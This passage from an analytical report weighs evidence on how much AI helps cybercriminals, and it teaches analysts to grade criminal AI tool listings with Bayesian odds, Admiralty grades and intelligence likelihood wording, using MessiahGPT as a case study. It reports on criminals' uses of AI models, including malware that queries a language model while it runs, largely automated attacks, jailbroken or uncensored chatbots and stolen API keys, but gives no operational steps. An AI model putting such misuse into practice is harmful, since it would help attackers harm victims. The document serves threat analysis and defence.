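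Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides studied different groups. Hughes and colleagues studied people who use underground forums, and explicitly left out governments and serious organised crime. Google's report includes groups linked to China, North Korea and Russia, as well as the prominent criminals behind the zero-day. Hughes and colleagues had expected new techniques to come mainly from organisations with large research budgets, such as state security services, and to spread slowly from there.

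Collier and Google were also describing different periods. Collier's forum data ended in December 2025, while Google was covering the months since its February report. The later update to the forum study found that members had started using Claude for coding in early 2026, though still without major disruption.

Google's phrase "industrial-scale" describes how much attackers use AI, while Collier was talking about how much they gain from it, and heavy use can bring small gains. Google supports the phrase mostly with examples. In one, a North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws. That is heavy use, but by one group. Google also says that attackers most commonly use language models for research and troubleshooting, as everyone else does.

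Google's language has changed quickly. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group was still describing "productivity gains", and in May it used the term "industrial-scale". It titled its September report *From Prompting to Autonomy* and its November report *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. Attackers may have changed that fast, since the models did. But unless Google repeats a count in the same way each time, readers can't separate a change in attackers from a change in vocabulary.

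The academics aren't neutral either. They have no security product to sell, but their paper begins by criticising the hype around AI risk, and they are sceptical of vendors' case studies in general. They cite a rebuttal of Anthropic's espionage report that suggests the AI-assisted attacks had a high failure rate.

One real conflict remains, over how much AI helps beginners. Hughes and colleagues found that AI had not significantly lowered the skill needed to enter cybercrime. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that AI had "effectively removed this barrier" for ransomware developers, and one of its headings in September 2026 was "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Townsend (2026) covered Google's September report under a headline with much the same claim, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. These statements are about the same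 sort of people and partly the same period.

The British ransomware seller seems to conflict with the forum researchers' findings, since the seller apparently had little skill and advertised on underground forums. But the seller could be a rare exception. If one relevant thread in 1,000 came from such a seller, a random sample of 300 threads would contain none of them about 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰). If the seller never mentioned AI, the researchers could also have read the thread without recognising that AI was involved.

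OpenAI's evidence is closer to the forum researchers' view. OpenAI reports in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that the people it banned were mostly adding AI to their existing ways of working rather than building new ones around it. Anthropic uses stronger language but says that none of the cyber operations in its September report depended on an entirely new technique, and that the change was in how much labour an attack requires.

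By late 2026, AI seems to have made some capable or determined attackers much more productive while helping the typical forum member far less. The evidence on beginners is too limited to say how many resemble the ransomware seller.

### What would settle it

The most useful missing number is the share of break-ins that show signs of AI use. Incident responders could estimate it by checking a random sample of break-ins against criteria written down beforehand. If they found signs in 40 of 400 cases, the estimate would be 10%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points.

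They would also need to apply the same criteria to code from before ChatGPT, because some people have always written tidy programs with too many comments. If 5% of the old programs also looked AI-written, about half of the 40 cases would be false alarms. The corrected count would still miss attackers who clean up their code, so it would be a rough minimum.

To learn whether AI helps beginners, researchers need to know what people could do before they had it. Providers could match banned accounts to forum accounts, as OpenAI did with the Telegram channel, and outside researchers could then read the older posts. If many people who were asking elementary questions in 2024 were breaking into companies in 2026, Anthropic would be right about the barrier. If most of those attackers had long records of hacking before they used AI, it would mainly be helping people who were already capable.

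Police could add to this by recording whether they find evidence of AI use each time they examine a suspect's devices. Cisco Talos has already shown that attackers' machines can hold such evidence. A sample of arrested people would overrepresent the careless, but it would include users of every model, which no provider's records do.

### Have listings given early warning?

Listings might still be useful if sellers advertised new kinds of misuse before investigators found them. Deepfakes made to pass identity checks look like a good test of this. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges often ask new customers for an identity document and a picture or video of their face, and by November 2025 Google had found sellers offering AI-generated images to get through these checks.

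Google gives neither the date of the first such listing nor a case in which a criminal passed a check this way, so its report can't show whether the listings or the misuse came first. In a later case, described in Anthropic's September 2026 report, a Russian-speaking criminal sent victims to imitation verification sites, let them complete the genuine check with their own faces, and then took over the verified session. The listings would have warned a bank that criminals wanted to defeat its identity checks, but a bank that prepared only for fake faces would have missed this attack.

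Some other cases have better dates, and they point in different directions:

- **Malware that consults a language model while it runs.** In June 2025, Google identified malware called PROMPTSTEAL that Russian state hackers were using against Ukraine. It asked a Qwen model for the commands it needed to find and copy documents. Hughes and colleagues found no serious malware of this kind for sale in forum data running to December 2025, so the listings they studied gave no warning.
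- **AI that carries out most of an attack.** Anthropic detected the Chinese espionage campaign in September 2025. Trellix described APEX AI in August 2026, so unless that service had been on sale for nearly a year, the advertisement came after the real thing.
- **Ransomware built with AI.** The British seller's first offer appeared about seven months before Anthropic's report. Anyone watching the forum could have known about the ransomware that early, but probably not about the AI.
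- **AI for romance scams.** Anthropic says that in 2025 someone set up a Telegram bot that wrote dating messages for other scammers. The much larger network of dating apps followed in April 2026. This is the most encouraging example, although different people ran the two operations and nothing shows that one led to the other.

A vague promise also shouldn't count as a warning just because something like it later happened. WormGPT's developer made his promise about antivirus products about 18 months before the British seller offered something similar, but it was already obvious that criminals would want such malware. Google's table lists capabilities so broad that almost any later case of AI-assisted cybercrime would match one.

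In a fair test, researchers would record specific claims from one quarter's listings and count how many had a confirmed case a year later. They would do the same with a list of predictions based only on the new capabilities of legitimate AI products. The predictions might well prove more accurate. Hughes and colleagues argue that the cybercrime underground rarely invents new technology and mostly adapts what legitimate industry has already developed. If so, a product launch is likely to be an earlier signal than a forum post.

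Listings for stolen AI accounts may be the most informative advertisements to watch. They make no impressive claims, but they closely match what Anthropic found attackers using. The company reports that criminals buy stolen keys from brokers and use them to run attacks, which saves money and makes the activity look like the real customer's. However, the activist and the ShinyHunters affiliates found or stole keys themselves, so counting the accounts for sale would not have revealed their attacks.

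## Putting a probability on a claim and wording it

Analysts rarely have account records or seized laptops. They usually have a listing, perhaps a test or a buyer's complaint, and some idea of how similar products turned out. From these they have to judge how likely a claim is to be true. Bayes' rule is the standard method for combining such evidence, and a numerical example shows how little a listing contributes.

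### How far a listing should move an estimate

The rule is simplest with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. To take new evidence into account, the analyst multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

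prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

"Prior" means before the evidence and "posterior" means after it. Dividing the odds by the odds plus one turns them back into a probability.

Take claim 3, that a tool does what its seller promises, and suppose an analyst starts at 20%. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.) The analyst then finds a listing with confident promises and a screenshot. If 90% of working tools have a listing like that, and 80% of useless ones do too, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125. The new odds are

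0.25 × 1.125 = 0.281

which is a probability of 0.281 / 1.281 = 22%. The listing adds only two points because the seller of a useless tool would have written nearly the same thing.

Next, an independent team runs a sound test. Suppose 80% of working tools pass it. The rest fail because the jailbreak was down that day, for example, or the tasks didn't suit them. Only 5% of useless tools pass, by luck. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.05 = 16, so the odds become

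0.281 × 16 = 4.5

and the probability is 4.5 / 5.5 = 82%.

| Evidence | Probability if the tool works | Probability if it is useless | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing only | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.1 | 22% |
| Listing, and one answer with unchecked code | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 31% |
| Listing, and a sound test that the tool passes | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 | 82% |
| Listing, and a sound test that the tool fails | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 6% |

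An answer with unchecked code is roughly what Sophos got from Luciferus, according to Markovic. This doesn't change the estimate much, because a test is valuable when useless tools rarely pass it, and a useless tool can also return a page of code.

The result also depends on the starting probability. After the same listing and successful test, an analyst who started at 5% would end at 49%, and one who started at 50% would end at 95%. Nobody has measured these likelihood ratios for criminal AI services, so the results are no more reliable than the guesses behind them. But it's hard to think of plausible guesses that would make a listing strong evidence for claim 3.

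### Ten reposts are not ten pieces of evidence

Suppose the seller posts the same listing on ten forums. An analyst who multiplied by 1.125 ten times would get a combined ratio of about 3.2 and raise the estimate from 20% to 45%, without having learned anything more about the tool.

Multiplying is valid only if each new item would still be more probable for a working tool than for a useless one, given what the analyst already knows. Copying a post takes almost no effort, so once the first listing exists, the other nine are about equally probable whether or not the tool works. Each therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the estimate stays at 22%.

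Trellix makes the best case for giving reposts some weight. It argues that DarkGPT's long run of advertisements on Telegram suggests that the service still earns enough to pay for its promotion. The advertisements are weak evidence that people are paying for the tool, and much weaker evidence that it works, since a scammer with a steady supply of new victims would also keep posting.

It is also easy to treat test results as independent when they are not. If two teams take their test requests from the seller's screenshots, the same flattering examples may mislead both, so the second result should count for less than the first.

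### Using a small sample

An analyst needs some basis for a starting probability. For claim 2, that buyers receive something, the analyst can use the purchases by Lin and colleagues, who paid for ten services and received seven.

The simplest way to use such a sample is to begin with a uniform prior, which treats every delivery rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before the purchases. After r deliveries in n orders, the average estimate is then

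(r + 1) / (n + 2) = (7 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 67%

The estimate is slightly below 70% because the prior pulls estimates from small samples toward 50%. The plausibility of each possible delivery rate p is proportional to p⁷ × (1 − p)³, the chance of seven deliveries and three failures in a particular order at that rate. Cutting off 2.5% of the area under that curve at each end leaves a 95% interval of roughly 39% to 89%.

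Ten purchases can rule out a market where hardly any sellers deliver, but not one where most sellers fail to deliver. If 70 of 100 orders were delivered, the interval for the delivery rate would be about 60% to 78%.

The figure also helps with claim 3, because a tool has to arrive before it can work. If 67% of sellers deliver, and 30% of the delivered tools do what the seller promised, the starting figure is

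0.67 × 0.30 = 20%

The 30% is a guess, but writing it down lets other people see which part of the estimate to dispute.

Even the interval for delivery may not apply to a listing from 2026. It accounts for chance in a sample of ten orders, but not for changes in the market or differences between sellers. Fake offers of access to Claude, for example, have appeared since those orders. Two of the three failed orders were for WormGPT and FraudGPT, famous names that attract impostors, and orders for an unknown brand may fail more or less often. Sellers might also have been less suspicious of a known criminal than of the researchers.

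One crude remedy is to give the old sample half its weight, treating it as 3.5 deliveries in five orders. The average is then 4.5 / 7 = 64%, and the interval widens. An analyst who thinks the market has changed completely should give the sample hardly any weight.

### Grading the source and the information separately

Intelligence officers had a simpler system long before anyone sold criminal chatbots. The Admiralty system, also called the NATO system, gives each piece of information a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content. *Admiralty Scale*, a set of labels for software that security teams use to share threat information, lists them as follows:

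| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The two ratings are separate because a reliable source can pass on a false story, and a seller with a long record of fraud may still be right that a particular jailbreak works.

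A grade of F means that the source has no reporting history, though people easily misread it as the worst grade. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) reproduces a table with this definition and a note that F is not a sign of distrust. Grade E requires a history of invalid information. A new account that advertises an AI tool in its first post therefore gets an F, while a seller whose last three products never arrived gets an E.

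Analysts also have to grade each statement rather than each report. Trellix is the source for its own account of a listing it found, but when it repeats the seller's description of the model, the seller is the source and Trellix's reputation shouldn't improve the grade. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) describes a similar rule in intelligence doctrine, under which officers are to keep facts separate from interpretations.

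A rating of 1 requires confirmation from someone who didn't get the information from the same place, so five news stories about one blog post aren't enough.

*The Underground Economist* (2026), from the threat intelligence firm ZeroFox, uses ordinary prose to separate its judgement of a seller from the seller's claims about a product. Its April 23 issue covers an advertisement for Apex AI on the Russian-language forum XSS. ZeroFox calls the seller, ApexDev, a "positively trending threat actor", but describes what the tool can do with words like "allegedly" and "touted". The tool was not due for release until April 20, eight days after the advertisement, so no customer could have confirmed the seller's claims when the advertisement appeared. Someone who remembered only that the seller was well regarded could easily give the product too much credit.

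No fixed rule converts the grades into likelihood ratios, and careful analysts may disagree about whether a story is "possibly true" or "doubtful". The system is most useful for preventing an anonymous seller's claim from seeming more credible because a respectable publisher reported it.

### What "likely" means

Words such as "likely" cause trouble because readers attach different numbers to them. US intelligence agencies therefore follow a scale set out in a document called Intelligence Community Directive 203:

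- almost no chance: 1% to 5%
- very unlikely: 5% to 20%
- unlikely: 20% to 45%
- roughly even chance: 45% to 55%
- likely: 55% to 80%
- very likely: 80% to 95%
- almost certain: 95% to 99%

On this scale, the invented tool was "unlikely" to work based on the listing and "very likely" to work based on the test. British agencies use a slightly different scale, in which "realistic possibility" means about 40% to 50%. Some readers would probably take that phrase to mean something much lower.

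"May" and "could" should not be on the list because they fit almost any probability. "Criminals could use this tool to attack hospitals" is true whether the probability is 1% or 90%.

Likelihood is how probable a claim is, and confidence is how good the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate are. An analyst can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Under Directive 203, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. When Sophos suspects "with low confidence" that Luciferus runs on Qwen, it means the evidence is weak, and a reader can't convert that into a percentage.

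An estimate can use the approved words and still be poorly supported. In June, ZeroFox described a seller of access to someone's systems who preferred to negotiate the price. It wrote that this "very likely" meant the seller saw the access as a premium asset, which on the American scale would be a probability of at least 80%. But a seller might also leave out the price to find out what buyers will pay, or because the seller has no access to sell. Unless ZeroFox had other evidence, even "likely" would have been generous.

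### The strongest sentence the evidence allows

The table pairs common kinds of evidence with the strongest sentence an analyst could write about an imaginary tool, X. The figures are invented.

| Evidence | Strongest sentence |
|---|---|
| One listing | "A seller is offering X and promises that it writes malware." |
| Many copies of the listing | "Someone is promoting X heavily." |
| A live website | "X had a working website in August." |
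| Payments to the seller's address | "People appear to have paid for X." |
| A completed purchase or free trial | "In August, X's seller gave one customer access to a chatbot." |
| One answer that nobody checked | "X responded to a request for malware with code, which the testers did not run." |
| Repeated tests, with the output run in isolation | "X wrote working programs in 12 of 20 attempts." |
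| The same tests on a current free model | "X did better than the free model on these tasks." |
| An AI provider's records or seized chats | "Criminals used X to write fraudulent emails." |
| An attack traced to X, with a known victim | "An attacker used X in a theft that cost a company $50,000." |
| The same, plus evidence that the attacker would have failed without X | "Without X, the company would probably have kept its money." |

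Each sentence can be weaker than the table allows, but making it stronger takes another kind of evidence.

### MessiahGPT: has anyone tested it?

MessiahGPT is a good case to practise on because it was widely covered despite thin evidence. Trellix, which found the listing on BreachForums, reported in August 2026 that the service also had a live website. Visitors could ask 50 free questions without registering, and the paid plans accepted only cryptocurrency. The seller promised many things, including "complete and compilable" ransomware, password-stealing programs, phishing kits and fraud guides.

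Trellix doesn't describe testing any of this. Its researchers could apparently have tried the service for free, though a company may have legal or ethical reasons not to ask a criminal chatbot for ransomware. Red Sky Alliance's *MessiahGPT*, apparently a repost of an article from the news site Hackread, notes that Trellix also reported no confirmed attacks using the service. Nobody seems to have published a test since.

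A search for MessiahGPT finds at least eight articles, most of which trace back to the same blog post. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT для плохих парней*, cites the news site GBHackers, which cites Trellix. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the model's design or training. Paubox, an email security company, got the story from Hackread and wrote that researchers found the service live "at the time of testing", which gives the impression that there was a test. Despite its headline, Cyber Security News' *New MessiahGPT AI Model Fueling Automated Ransomware and Phishing Attacks* describes no attacks, and it warns that the technical claims are unverifiable. These stories barely raise the probability of any claim, because they would exist whether or not MessiahGPT worked.

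One article, from Cybersecurity Dive, does contain separate information. It reports that researchers at the consulting firm Accenture and at Google Cloud also saw MessiahGPT advertised on an English-language forum in July, and that the service "was also used by hackers" whom the two companies had cited in a presentation at the Black Hat security conference. But its only details come from the advertisement. A separate Cybersecurity Dive article about the same presentation describes attackers turning to open-weight models and doesn't mention MessiahGPT. Accenture or Google may have unpublished evidence of use, or "advertised to hackers" may have become "used by hackers" in the retelling.

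### Grading the six claims

The estimates below are judgements, and another analyst could reasonably put several of them 10 or 20 percentage points higher or lower. Each grade applies to whoever makes the claim.

| Claim about MessiahGPT | Who makes it | Grade | Estimate | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone is offering it | Trellix | B1 | 99% | Almost certain |
| 2. Buyers receive something | The seller | F2 | 75% | Likely |
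| 3. It writes working malware and phishing material, as promised | The seller | F4 | 30% | Unlikely |
| 4. It does more than free tools | The seller | F5 | 10% | Very unlikely |
| 5. At least one criminal has used it for a real crime | Trellix, Cybersecurity Dive | B3 | 60% | Likely |
| 6. It has caused harm that would not otherwise have happened | Cyber Security News, by implication | C5 | 10% | Very unlikely |

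Claim 1 gets a 1 for credibility because Accenture and Google Cloud saw an advertisement separately.

The Indiana purchases suggest a probability of about 67% for claim 2. The free questions justify a slightly higher figure, because a seller who never meant to deliver would have less reason to set up a chatbot. But "live" may mean only that the website loaded, and a free trial may differ from the paid service.

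The 30% for claim 3 is higher than the 20% in the worked example because sellers in 2026 can choose from much better backend models than sellers in 2023 could, and because "compilable" is a low bar. But Kommersant reported on a service whose port scanning and self-changing viruses turned out to be invented, and MessiahGPT's list of supposed abilities is longer than that service's.

The seller also claims to have trained the model from scratch. According to the listing, it is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many specialised parts, with 128 parts in total and 16 in use at a time. The numbers sound technical, but they cost nothing to make up or adapt from the published description of an open model. Investigators have identified the backends of at least 13 criminal AI tools, with varying certainty, and none was a model that the seller had trained. With a uniform prior, zero in 13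 gives

(0 + 1) / (13 + 2) = 7%

Training a model is expensive, which suggests a lower figure. But an unknown model would be hard to recognise with the methods investigators use, which suggests a higher one, so 5% seems about right. A claim with several parts can't be more probable than its least probable part, so the chance that everything in the listing is true is at most 5%.

For claim 4, the seller offers a table comparing MessiahGPT with ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral-Large. The newest of these, DeepSeek-V3, was about 20 months old when Trellix published its report. The table compares which models refuse requests, and free uncensored models already answer nearly all of them. Paubox cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which found that most AI-assisted malware development involved well-known methods, with a median of 55 existing malware examples that did the same job. The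 best argument for a higher estimate is that a beginner who can't install an open model might gain something from a website that works at once.

Claim 5 is more probable than claim 3 because a criminal can use a tool even if it works badly. The service is free to try and advertised on a large criminal forum, so somebody has probably used it to draft at least one fraudulent message. I have low confidence in this estimate because it rests on general reasoning, not a recorded case. It also doesn't justify Trellix's phrase "in active use", which suggests regular use by many people. I would put the probability of such widespread use at no more than 20%.

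Claim 6 would need evidence of a victim, and nobody has named one. Even if someone did, the attacker could probably have done the same thing with another tool.

Ticong (2026), in *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware*, reports that the public website promotes much tamer uses than the forum listing does: coding, authorised security testing and research with open sources. The operator may be seeking legal cover, or may have changed the product. Anyone who tests the service now should record which set of promises they are testing.

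We would learn more from a sound test than we have from all the articles. With the likelihood ratios from the worked example, a pass would raise the estimate for claim 3 from 30% to 87%, and a failure would lower it to 8%. Until then, a fair summary might be: "In August 2026, a seller on BreachForums was offering MessiahGPT, a chatbot that supposedly writes ransomware and phishing pages, from $8 a month. Its website was live. Trellix did not report testing it, and there is no public record of an attack that used it."

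### Questions to ask of a report based on listings

- Who saw the listing first-hand, and which of the other sources are repeating them?
- Does the total refer to posts, listings, sellers or products?
- Which sites did the researchers search, in which languages, and how often?
- Did anyone obtain the product, and was it the version that customers pay for?
- Who chose the test tasks, how many attempts did they make, and did they run the output?
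- How did a current free model do on the same tasks?
- What evidence of criminal use comes from someone other than the seller?
- Is the headline or summary stronger than the findings?
- Would the same evidence exist if the tool were useless?
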